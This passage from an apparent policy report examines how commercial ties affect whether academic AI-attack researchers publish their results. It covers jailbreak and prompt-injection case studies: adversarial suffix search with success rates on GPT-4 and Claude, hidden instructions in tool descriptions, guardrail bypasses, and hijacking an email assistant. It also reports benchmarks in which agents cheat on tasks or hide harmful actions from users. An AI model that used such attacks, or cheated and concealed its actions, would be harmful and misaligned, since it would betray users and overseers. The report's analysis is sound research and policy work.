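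That exemption could cover much AI security work. A founder could study jailbreaks at the university four days a week and sell a jailbreak filter on the fifth, with no money or equipment passing between the university and the company. The compliance office would generally not intervene. On a sponsored project, however, the founder would still have to declare the shares, and the office could decide that the research affects their value.

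Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflict of Interest/Commitment Policy* (1988, last revised in 2012) allows consulting for up to a day a week, provided this does not "inhibit the publication of research findings" from the person's regular university work. However, a founder who thinks of an attack while consulting can argue that it isn't a university finding. The policy relies mainly on people's own judgment and rejects a "quasi-judicial system" for monitoring conflicts. It forbids researchers to withhold information from their research sponsors for personal benefit but has no equivalent rule about withholding it from the public.

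Students can lose the most when a supervisor withholds results, because they need publications to get jobs. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon need their department head's approval before consulting for a spinout. The Danforth Center's *Research Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023), from a plant-science institute, guarantees trainees the freedom to publish in a timely fashion. Some conflict management plans elsewhere also forbid a conflicted researcher to restrict publication, but allow reasonable delays. These plans protect students only after a university has found a conflict and written a plan.

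### What conferences require

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which set their own disclosure rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors in its 2025 paper template to declare their funding and competing interests, meaning related financial activities outside the work itself. Shares in a company that sells guardrails would presumably count. Authors put these declarations in the acknowledgments, which they leave out of the anonymous version that reviewers see, so the declarations can make readers of the published paper more sceptical but don't affect its review.

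The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) was more explicit in its 2024 call for papers. In the final version of a paper, authors had to disclose any financial interest related to the research, in addition to the usual list of grants. The organizers gave the example of a professor who is also chief technology officer of a malware analysis company. The conference also expected authors who found a vulnerability to protect affected users, normally by telling the maker of the vulnerable product 45 to 90 days before publication. The conflict-of-interest policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs another major security conference, mostly covers who may review or edit a paper.

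In 2025 USENIX Security began requiring authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their data and code or explain why they could not. This is probably the most useful conference rule for attack research, because a team that publishes a method and its success rates but withholds the attack strings (Level 2 on the disclosure scale) has to give a reason in public. The reason might not be the real one, but readers can compare it with what the team later does with the strings. NeurIPS is more lenient. Authors may answer on its checklist that they are not releasing code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to the contribution.

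### Results that never become papers

All these conference rules apply only when a researcher submits a paper, so a researcher who turns an attack into a product without writing it up has nothing to declare to a conference. The university may well know about the researcher's company, because the federal rules require a declaration with a grant application, but nobody routinely asks about unpublished findings.

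Leaving out a result arguably biases the reporting of research, which would bring it within the PHS definition of a conflict. But PHS requires a university to review past research for bias only when somebody has failed to identify or manage a conflict in time. A founder who declares every share and follows the management plan therefore does not trigger a review. A stronger declaration would close this gap only if it covered unpublished findings as well as shares and fees.

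NSF expects researchers to promptly submit all significant findings from its grants for publication, according to the University of Utah's summary of NSF's rules, *2024 Proposal & Awards Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)*. But researchers decide which findings are significant, and "promptly" is not a deadline, so a commercial motive could easily affect their judgment of what to submit and when without their noticing.

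NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) also requires researchers with grants awarded since January 22, 2026 to share all the data behind a publication when it comes out. Read literally, this means they should release the attack strings with any NSF-funded paper that reports attack success rates. Researchers can request an exception, for example to protect privacy or the validity of results, but they have to justify it in the data plan they submit with the proposal, when they may not know how dangerous the attacks will be. The rule could therefore lead a cautious researcher not to publish at all, since it covers only data behind a publication.

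NSF adds that keeping intellectual property rights does not reduce researchers' responsibility to make their results available. NSF is right that a founder's ownership of an invention is no reason to hide it, but it attaches no specific check to this responsibility. The wording may soon change, because NSF was still taking comments on a replacement for the whole guide in late November 2026, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of biological societies.

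### Do commercial ties keep results out of print?

The best evidence comes from the life sciences, where companies have paid for university research for decades. *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal, Campbell and colleagues, 1997) surveyed faculty at the 50 US universities with the most NIH funding. Of the 2,167 who responded (64% of those approached), about one in five had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years.

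The most common reason was to allow for a patent application, which 46% of the delayers gave. Another 31% wanted to protect their scientific lead, and 28% wanted to slow the spread of results they found unwelcome. (People could give more than one reason.)

After adjustment for other differences, researchers who had helped commercialize university research had about three times the odds of delaying publication. If 12% of other researchers delayed, about 30% of this group would. Industry funding of a researcher's work was associated with only about a one-third increase in the odds. The difference suggests that owning a stake in the result may matter more than taking a company's grant, although researchers with valuable findings are also the most likely to start companies.

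Non-commercial motives also cause a lot of withholding. In *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002), Campbell, Clarridge and colleagues surveyed geneticists and other life scientists at 100 US universities. Among geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published paper, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, though only about a tenth of all requests failed. More than a quarter of geneticists said they had been unable to confirm published research because someone refused them data. Geneticists who had refused a request most often cited the effort involved (80%), followed by protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish (64%) and protecting their own (53%).

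*Delay and Secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2015) examines sponsorship directly, using data on individual German academics. It concludes that industry sponsorship restricts the disclosure of academic research. Researchers who attract outside money differ from those who don't, and the paper tries to correct for this. The correction makes it better evidence about cause than a simple comparison, but the result still depends on correctly modelling who gets sponsored.

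Other studies have found that commercially active academics publish more. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction of (Public) Research Output* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009) followed 3,862 academic life scientists. After weighting the data to account for who chooses to patent, it found that patenting increased the number of papers and did not change their quality. Patenting may also have shifted researchers towards questions of commercial interest. *Industry Funding and University Professors' Research Performance* (Gulbrandsen and Smeby, 2005) found that professors in Norway with industry funding reported more publications than those without.

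There may be a limit to this. In an earlier paper, *Participation of Life-Science Faculty in Research Relationships with Industry* (1996), Blumenthal and colleagues found that faculty who got more than two-thirds of their research funding from industry were less productive academically than those who got a smaller share. Of faculty with any industry funding, 14.5% said their work had led to trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without.

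These findings are compatible. Suppose one researcher makes twelve discoveries and publishes nine, while another makes six and publishes them all. The first has published more but has also withheld a quarter of the results. A count of published papers would show the first researcher's higher output but omit the three withheld discoveries. Those three may also be the most valuable, if the researcher withheld them for their commercial value.

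### How far this applies to attacks on AI

Most of these surveys are more than twenty years old and come from fields where patents matter a great deal, so they are probably a poor guide to how often attack researchers withhold results. Machine-learning researchers commonly post papers online long before a journal could print them, and someone who waits six months may lose the credit to a rival, so there should be less delay than in biology. But when a biologist delays a paper for a patent, the patent office usually publishes the application anyway. No similar process makes a private attack library public, so what an AI security company holds back may stay hidden for longer.

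The surveys are more useful for understanding motives. They show that researchers withhold results for commercial reasons often enough to matter, and that even researchers without a company have many selfish reasons to do the same. So a university researcher who withholds an attack may not be thinking about money or safety, and may just want to get another paper out of it.

Rates of withheld results in medicine are hard to apply to AI attacks because withholding some attacks protects the public. Hiding a drug's side effect protects no patients, so a high rate of hidden results in medicine is plainly bad. If a survey found that AI researchers with company shares withheld twice as many attack strings as those without, the shares might be responsible, or the shareholders might have found more dangerous attacks. The survey would have to compare attacks of similar severity to distinguish these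 explanations.

The biomedical evidence applies best to results that are unfavorable to a researcher's own company. A researcher who sells a guardrail and finds an attack that gets past it is in much the same position as the scientists who delayed unwelcome results. The risk of misuse may justify keeping the attack string secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the guardrail's failure rate from customers.

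## Companies founded by academic attack researchers

Gray Swan, which tests AI models and sells protection for them, grew out of attack research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its founders became known for publishing an attack together with the code to run it. The company now runs contests in which thousands of people attack AI models, and it trains its products on the results. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gray Swan has an extensive public record, so it is a good case for studying how starting a business affects what attack researchers publish.

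### The 2023 attack

In July 2023 Andy Zou, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* with professors Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson and other colleagues. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand. Zou and his colleagues wrote a program that searched for odd-looking strings of text that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. One string often worked for many different requests. Strings found on small open-weight models also worked on commercial models whose internals the team could not see. By trying several strings per request, the team got GPT-3.5 to comply with about 87% of harmful requests, GPT-4 with about 47% and Claude 2 with about 2%.

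The team warned the companies whose models it had attacked, then released the code that generates the strings, which is Level 4 on the disclosure scale. The team argued, probably correctly, that the method was simple enough for any determined group to find. The release also let other researchers test defences against a standard attack.

Publishing an attack that others could run was also very good for the researchers. When Gray Swan (2024) launched publicly a year later, its announcement mentioned that the New York Times, CNN and the Washington Post had covered the research behind its products. A new security company would find it hard to buy that sort of attention, and an attack that nobody else could run would have received less of it.

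### Products, money and customers

According to its launch announcement of July 16, 2024, the company was led by two Carnegie Mellon faculty members and two founders of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It offered two products: Shade, which tests a customer's AI systems automatically, and Cygnet, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the team had retrained to resist attacks. Anyone could try Cygnet free on a web page or pay to use it in bulk.

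Gray Swan kept releasing attack code at first. Its *Latest News* lists nanoGCG, a lighter, easier-to-use version of the 2023 attack program, as free software from July 25, 2024. That October the company introduced AgentHarm, a benchmark for how readily AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and opened Arena, a site where people compete for prizes by attacking models. Gray Swan ran one of the early contests with the UK AI Security Institute, offering $170,000 in prizes, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped sponsor it. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched Arena in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes.

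According to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), Arena contestants have generated more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train the models behind its other products, Shade and the guardrail Cygnal. A contestant's attack can therefore end up in a paid product even if nobody publishes it.

Link's announcement, from May 2026, is mainly about Gray Swan's $40 million funding round, led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. The venture arm of Snowflake, a data company, also invested. Snowflake has built Cygnal into its own platform, and its security chief praises Gray Swan in the announcement. Such overlaps are common in venture capital, but they make the praise less useful as evidence.

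The announcement also says that Gray Swan has more than 20 customers and is cited in 11 recent system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe the models' tests. The citations are decent evidence that the big developers trust Gray Swan with their models, often before release, but weaker evidence of openness, because each developer decides which results go into its own system card.

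The size of the contest community is harder to determine. AI Summit NY's exhibitor page *Gray Swan AI* lists more than 12,000 active red teamers, Link lists more than 15,000, and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists over 23,000. The community may have grown between these counts. But only some members supply working attacks. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people took part and 1,179 of them broke at least one model, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. That is still far more people than any university lab could recruit.

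### Kolter's three jobs

Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. He co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief scientist. He also sits on OpenAI's board, where he chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI (2024) announced Zico Kolter's appointment to its board about three weeks after Gray Swan's launch. In the announcement, OpenAI called him Gray Swan's chief technical adviser but did not mention that he had co-founded the company, or what he would do if the work of the board's Safety and Security Committee involved it.

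The committee has four members and can halt a release it considers unsafe, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI and can observe the for-profit board's meetings. He told O'Brien that the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had dealt with a problem, but would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

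Suppose Gray Swan tests a new OpenAI model and finds that hidden instructions easily hijack it. Kolter's committee might then have to weigh a report that OpenAI bought from his own company. Delaying the release might annoy OpenAI, a Gray Swan customer, or lead it to buy more testing. Kolter would therefore have a financial interest in the committee's decision, assuming he still holds a founder's stake. This conflict could arise even if everyone acted in good faith, and nothing public suggests that Kolter has favoured either company.

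The usual remedy is recusal, meaning that a director stays out of decisions in which they have an interest. OpenAI may well have such an arrangement for Kolter, but outsiders cannot observe it because the committee's work is confidential. A broad recusal could also exclude one of the world's leading experts on jailbreaks from the discussions where he is most useful. It would make more sense to keep him out of decisions to hire Gray Swan and have someone else assess its reports. OpenAI could publish a short rule like that without revealing anything about its models.

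The three jobs also affect publication differently. As a professor, Kolter has good reason to publish a new attack. At Gray Swan, he can add it to Shade. If he hears of it in a committee meeting, he presumably has to keep it confidential. When an attack stays private, someone outside all three institutions cannot tell which job was the reason.

### Hendrycks sells his stake

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was another founder of Gray Swan. In 2024 the Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, argued that Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to provide the auditing data the bill would require. If so, Hendrycks was promoting a bill that could bring his own company business.

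Gray Swan replied nine days after its launch. It took no position on the bill, said it would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements, and promised never to become a compliance auditor (Gray Swan, 2024). Hendrycks gave up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

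Divestment is a stronger remedy than disclosure because it removes the financial interest rather than leaving readers to allow for it. Hendrycks helped start Gray Swan and could still care how it did after divesting, but he no longer stood to make money from the law. Divestment is harder to apply to Kolter's case, because a rule that attack researchers must give up their companies before advising a developer would leave developers with fewer advisers who know how attacks work.

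### Ranking the customers

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public website that ranks AI models on safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, and anyone may reuse the charts and their data. Gray Swan keeps the tests private so that developers cannot train on them, which puts the tracker at about Level 2 on the disclosure scale.

Some of the developers Gray Swan ranks are its customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Gray Swan keeps editorial control of the results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

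One worry is that Gray Swan goes easy on the companies that pay it. The table compares its known ties with results from two of the tests. The first measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, and the second measures the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections succeeds.

| Developer | Tie to Gray Swan | Cheating on tasks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer; Kolter is on its board | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% (best) | Not among the leaders named by InternetUA |
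| Anthropic | Customer and contest sponsor | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% each | Close behind the best |
| Google DeepMind | Past client and contest sponsor | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% (worst) | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% (best) |
| Nvidia | Partner on 12 new benchmarks | Among the worst | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% (worst) |

The rankings do not look like crude favouritism. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have ties to Gray Swan, took the top seven places for cheating, but companies with ties also came last on both tests. Small differences in rank mean little, since Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's cheating rate.

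Even if Gray Swan runs every test honestly, a developer might still score better because it is a customer. Gray Swan gets many of the tracker's attacks from Arena and also uses Arena to train Shade, so a developer that buys Shade can practise against attacks from much the same source as the public test. Gray Swan could check for this bias by comparing customers with other developers on attacks that contestants invented after the customers' last round of testing.

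Gray Swan also has a reason to make models in general look weak, since it sells protection for them. On December 2 it added a prompt-injection result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently the same model with Gray Swan's protection. Nemotron itself had the worst score on that test. The protected version may be much safer, but Gray Swan wrote the test, keeps the questions private and sells the product, so nobody else can easily confirm it.

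Others who evaluate AI models have started to publish conditions for independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators working inside AI companies have no other significant commercial business with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it. These conditions apply to embedded evaluators, not public rankings, but Gray Swan would struggle to meet the letter's condition at any developer that buys much from it.

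Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses more. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their staff. In 2025 it took no money from developers, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations. The same figures for Gray Swan would be very informative to readers of the tracker. Gray Swan has not many more than 20 customers, so losing a single large one could noticeably reduce its revenue.

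Even full accounts would not show the pressure created by the prospect of future access to models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the Forum's independence standard cannot deal with this pressure. Evaluators who want early access to the next model, including non-profits and academics, have a reason to criticize the current one less harshly, even if nobody pays them.

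### Three other companies

Robust Intelligence, Invariant Labs and Mindgard also grew out of universities, and all three published attacks after their founding.

Yaron Singer, then a computer science professor at Harvard, co-founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 with a former student, Kojin Oshiba. Singer's earlier papers were largely mathematical and contained little that an attacker could run. In December 2023, researchers from the company and from universities published *Tree of Attacks*, in which one language model writes and refines jailbreaks for another. The method worked on GPT-4 for more than 80% of the requests they tried, and they released the code. Cisco bought the company in 2024.

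The founders of Invariant Labs came from ETH Zurich, where they had worked on programming tools for language models and on proving that neural networks resist small changes to their inputs. They usually published code. In 2024 they and university colleagues released AgentDojo, a set of tasks and attacks for testing AI agents against prompt injection. In April 2025 the company showed that an attacker could hide instructions in the description of a tool an agent uses, and posted working examples. Snyk, a software security company, bought Invariant two months later.

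Peter Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University, co-founded Mindgard in 2022, around the time his group was publishing work on model theft. In 2025 Garraghan and colleagues showed that small changes to the characters in a prompt could get attacks past six guardrails, including ones from Microsoft and Meta, and Mindgard put a set of the altered prompts online. Mindgard sells testing, so it can benefit when other companies' guardrails fail.

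All three teams released more material that an attacker could use after they had something to sell than before, which suggests that founding a company doesn't simply make researchers secretive. But their publications don't include what the companies found and kept private. Robust Intelligence and Mindgard also began before language-model attacks became a large field, so their founders had fewer such attacks to publish before founding them.

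### What a company changes

A founder who still works at a university may need both the university and the company to approve a paper. The university checks for anything worth patenting, and the company checks whether the paper gives away something it sells. These checks may only delay a paper about a defence, but the company may prefer that a paper about an attack is never published.

Confidentiality towards customers is probably a bigger obstacle to publication. An academic who attacks a released model from outside can usually decide when to publish. If the same person tests the model for its developer before release, the contract normally determines who may see the results. The company is therefore least free to write about the models it has the best access to. The researcher may also feel unable to publish a similar attack found independently at the university, for fear that the customer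 will think it came from the confidential work.

A start-up may also have little time to write papers. A paper can take weeks of extra experiments and replies to reviewers, while an attack can go into a testing product as soon as it works. When a start-up publishes little, outsiders cannot tell whether it is short of time or keeping its attacks secret.

Students' incentives depend on whether they own part of the company. Zou, the lead author of the 2023 paper, co-founded Gray Swan and so shared in whatever the company earned from the research. A student in the same lab without shares gains nothing from keeping an attack private. Such students may push hardest for publication in a founder's lab, provided they do their attack research there and not as contract work for the company.

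Investors want something that competitors cannot easily copy. On its exhibitor page, Gray Swan advertises threat intelligence that "simply doesn't exist anywhere else". Publishing all of Arena's successful attacks would make that claim untrue. The $40 million investment did not create this incentive to withhold the data, but it presumably strengthened it.

Companies can also make more research public than a university would. Gray Swan has paid out over $1 million in prizes, and contestants in its November 2026 contest made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Few academic groups could afford an experiment like that. Developers have also let Gray Swan test models before release, and they publish some of the results in system cards.

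Papers also bring in business. The exhibitor page includes the line "We didn’t read about these attacks in papers; we wrote the papers." A security company cannot easily prove its skill by describing work it did under a confidentiality agreement, but it can point to a well-known paper. Founders therefore have a lasting reason to publish, at least when the finding is impressive and does not embarrass a customer.

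These pressures together suggest that a spinout will publish its methods and keep its data private. A company gets credit for publishing methods, which are hard to keep secret for long. Publishing a large stock of recent attacks earns little credit and removes much of their commercial value. Gray Swan roughly fits this pattern. It released nanoGCG for free, which improved on code that was already public, and it keeps the tracker's test questions private.

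But safety could also explain this split, as it could for Lakera's withheld attacks. A string that gets a 2026 model to help with biological weapons is much more dangerous than one that worked on GPT-3.5.

### Testing for a drop in openness

None of these four companies' records shows a clear drop in openness after founding. The records are too few and too mixed to rule out a drop, and they omit whatever the companies never published. The life-science surveys that linked commercial ties to delayed publication compared different researchers, so they can't show whether the same people became more secretive after starting a company.

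A proper test would take every academic who founded an AI security company and score their attack papers from the three years before and after on the 0-to-4 disclosure scale. It would do the same for researchers who never founded a company, matched on field, seniority and the severity of their attacks, because norms across the field may have changed. If the founders' average fell from 3.4 to 2.6 while the other group's fell from 3.3 to 2.8, the founders would have become less open by 0.8 and the other group by 0.5. Founding a company might explain the difference of 0.3.

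Even that could mislead, because people tend to start companies just after a big success, such as a famous paper released with code. Their next few papers might look less open only because the earlier one was exceptional. Using several years of papers from before and after the founding would help.

Attacks that never became papers are harder to count, since every published paper scores at least 1. Companies would have to supply those numbers. Gray Swan could do so without releasing any attack strings. It could sort the successful attacks from its 2024 contests by technique, then report how many of those techniques have since become public and how many of the unpublished ones still work on any current model.

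## Private libraries of attacks

Companies that sell AI security keep large collections of working attacks and publish only a small part of them. Gray Swan advertises on its home page that most of the attacks it tests with "haven't been published yet". A company can use its collection to train a guardrail, supply an automated testing tool or build a benchmark, and the attacks are more valuable for all three uses while they stay private.

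### Where the attacks come from

Members of the public supply most of the attacks. Gray Swan runs prize contests, and Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game where players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Gray Swan's general contest terms give the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share every entry "for any purpose". Contestants must keep their attacks private until the company has awarded the prizes. In a large contest in spring 2025, they had to wait until 30 days after the contest ended, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*.

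After that, these rules don't stop a contestant from posting an attack online or giving it to a competitor. Unlike ZDI, which pays finders for exclusivity, Gray Swan relies on contestants not getting around to publishing their attacks.

People who keep private libraries of attacks may have little reason to publish them. In the 1990s, people who found software flaws could earn a reputation only by showing their work, but a leaderboard can build someone's reputation without making their methods public. Gray Swan offers contestants in *Proving Ground*, its series of weekly challenges, a "verified track record" that helps them get hired. The ten people with the most successful attacks in the 2025 contest could also get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

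Customers can add to a library too. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) let the company use what customers send through its products, and what they get back, to improve those products unless the two sides agree otherwise. The traffic a guardrail filters includes real attacks, so it could be a valuable source. The terms date from the company's launch, and large customers may well have negotiated stricter ones.

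Most attempts fail, so the company has to find the ones that worked. This is easy in Gandalf, where the password either leaks or doesn't, but harder with agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gray Swan identified successful attacks in a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 contestants tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in emails, code or web pages. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply hid this from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked what the agent had done and a language model graded the reply.

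After removing duplicates, Gray Swan had about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. It kept up to nine successes for each combination of model and scenario, which gave it a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. It had built its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the 2025 contest in a similar way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 successes. A stricter automated judge and a limit of five attacks per combination reduced the successes to 4,700.

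Even the attacks that survive this filtering are unreliable. When the team reran the 2,679 attacks, many failed on the model they had broken before, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Someone has to keep retesting a library, so a rival who obtained an old copy would gain less than one might expect.

### What the companies do with them

According to Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, Gray Swan's testing tool, Shade, replays the contestants' attacks against customers' systems, and the company's guardrail, Cygnal, blocks them in live use. Madrona is an investor in Gray Swan and so has a reason to praise the products, but Gray Swan describes them in much the same way.

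Gray Swan's sales page, *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, promises Shade customers tests against attacks that nobody has publicly documented, "giving you a window your competitors don’t have". It also tells them, "This isn’t a research lab publishing papers." Gray Swan does publish papers and promotes them on its exhibitor page, but they mostly describe how the contests went, and most of the attacks stay in the products.

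Contestants have heard different things about how Gray Swan uses their attacks. In the rules for the 2025 contest, Gray Swan promised that it "doesn’t train our defenses on your attacks" and that entries would help the labs and the UK AI Security Institute. But Gray Swan now trains Cygnal and Shade on attacks from Arena, as Link announced in May 2026. Both statements can be true if the promise covered only the 2025 contest and Gray Swan left those attacks out of its training data. Contestants have no way to check, and the general terms would allow either use.

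Attacks alone are not enough to train a guardrail, because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) therefore judge a defence in *Gandalf the Red* by both the share of attackers who fail and the share of ordinary users who finish what they were doing without a false alarm. To do well on the second measure, a company also needs plenty of harmless messages, including ones that look like attacks.

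A company that uses one library for both training and testing has to keep some attacks out of training. If it gives attacks to an AI developer, it also has to hold some back for testing, because the developer will probably train on the ones it receives. In both cases, outsiders have to trust that the company did so.

Lakera's researchers have also explained why good attacks are valuable. Bazinska and colleagues call strong attacks the most crucial part of a realistic security test, and note that nobody has released a method for generating them automatically. Their 210 best attacks made up 0.1% of everything players submitted. The ranking of 34 models stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed which attacks they used, but the quality of the attacks affected it more than any other aspect of the selection they varied.

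If so, the size of a library is a poor measure of its worth. Companies advertise size anyway. When Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in 2025, ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* reported that Lakera's products drew on more than 80 million "adversarial patterns" from Gandalf. Most of them are probably weak by the standard of Lakera's own benchmark.

### How much they release

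Lakera has been fairly open with some of its data. Pfister and colleagues released 279,000 attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to steal a password, though the company later held back the strongest attacks in its b3 benchmark. The Gandalf release posed little safety risk because a password stolen in a game is harmless, and it cost Lakera little money because the company had millions more attempts.

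For comparison, Microsoft published every attack from its prompt-injection contest, LLMail-Inject, while MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes benchmarks, published none of the attacks in its jailbreak test. The last column uses the disclosure scale, on which 4 is full release and 0 is no public trace.

| Collection | What came in | What the public got | What stayed private | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
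| Gandalf (Lakera) | Players' attempts to extract a password | 279,000 attacks | The rest of the game's data | 4 for the released part |
| b3 (Lakera) | 194,331 attacks, 10,935 of them successful | Code and a weaker set of attacks | The 210 strongest attacks | 3 |
| ART (Gray Swan) | 1.8 million attempts, about 62,000 successes | A paper with a few shortened examples | 4,700 attacks behind a private leaderboard | 2 |
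| 2026 contest (Gray Swan) | About 272,000 attempts, 8,648 successes | Testing code and 95 attacks | The other 8,553 successes | 3 |
| LLMail-Inject (Microsoft) | 461,640 attempts, 208,095 different prompts | All the prompts and the contest's code | None of the attacks | 4 |
| Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (MLCommons) | 12 known jailbreak techniques | Methods and pooled results | Prompts, templates, code and the list of techniques | 2 |

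The 95 published attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contest are about 1.1% of its successful attacks. All 95 worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and none worked on the closed models. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that this made them "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems". This does little to protect people who run Qwen, because no developer can push a fix to their copies. Protecting the big closed models first is still a reasonable way to limit harm, but it is also convenient for Gray Swan, because the companies behind several of those models are its customers.

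The company gave up little by publishing the 95 attacks, because they were among the weakest in its library. None of the benchmark attacks that contestants had used to break Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break. The 44 benchmark attacks that had broken Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Criminals and rival security companies would both want those 44 most, so Gray Swan would have reason to keep them private whether it aimed to prevent misuse or to protect its business.

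Gray Swan shared the rest of the 2026 data with some organisations outside the company. The labs that took part received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. Anyone else can ask Gray Swan for an evaluation on the full benchmark. Telling the affected developers counts in the company's favour. But a developer outside the partnership may not have received the attacks on its own model, and a start-up building a competing guardrail gets only the 95.

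ART has been less open than its makers first suggested. They planned to release the test cases but keep a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and overfitting (tuning a model to the test). *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Microsoft's contest, lists what appears to be the ART data as unreleased.

Abdelnabi and colleagues had a reason to draw that contrast, since they were presenting a dataset they had released in full. In their contest, 839 people tried to make an email assistant send a message its user had not asked for. Of the 208,095 published prompts, about 29,000 got the assistant to send the message, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. Between the contest's two rounds, the organizers turned the first round's attacks into a blocklist that also caught close paraphrases. Anyone can now build a similar blocklist from the published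 data.

The release was useful to other defenders. SecAlign, a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, had failed less than 5% of the time on earlier public tests, but it failed 32% of the time on attacks from LLMail-Inject. The data may also help attackers. The researchers had a model summarize the techniques that worked and used the summary to write 500 new attacks, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 10 against the stronger GPT-5.2.

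Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) gives the purpose as helping "us, and others" test and build defences. Microsoft sells a prompt injection filter, Prompt Shield, so having a security product does not by itself make a company secretive. But attack data is a tiny part of Microsoft's business, whereas Gray Swan and Lakera would give away much more of what they sell if they published theirs. Microsoft also gains if others make email assistants safer, and it kept private the data it had used to train Prompt Shield.

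### Sponsors as co-authors

AI developers helped sponsor Gray Swan's 2026 contest, which ranked their models. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on it. Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design and on the paper. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The two government institutes advised on the scoring.

The results might make a reader suspicious, because attackers succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company that proposed the contest. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against it, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst performer, whose maker, Google, has no co-author on the paper.

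The design made some kinds of favouritism difficult. Contestants saw the models under made-up names that differed from person to person, and the default model was effectively random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. In most scenarios, a program determined whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models so that it could compare the models themselves.

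These measures could not stop a sponsor from steering the choice of scenarios towards ones its model handled well, but there is some outside evidence that this did not happen. Two smaller Claude models came top on Lakera's b3, which used different attacks and scenarios. Meta's involvement did not obviously help it either, since its SecAlign was among the open-weight models, which generally did worse than the closed ones. The ranking is probably about right, but the sponsors' influence over what the paper emphasizes is harder to judge.

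### A non-profit that withholds more

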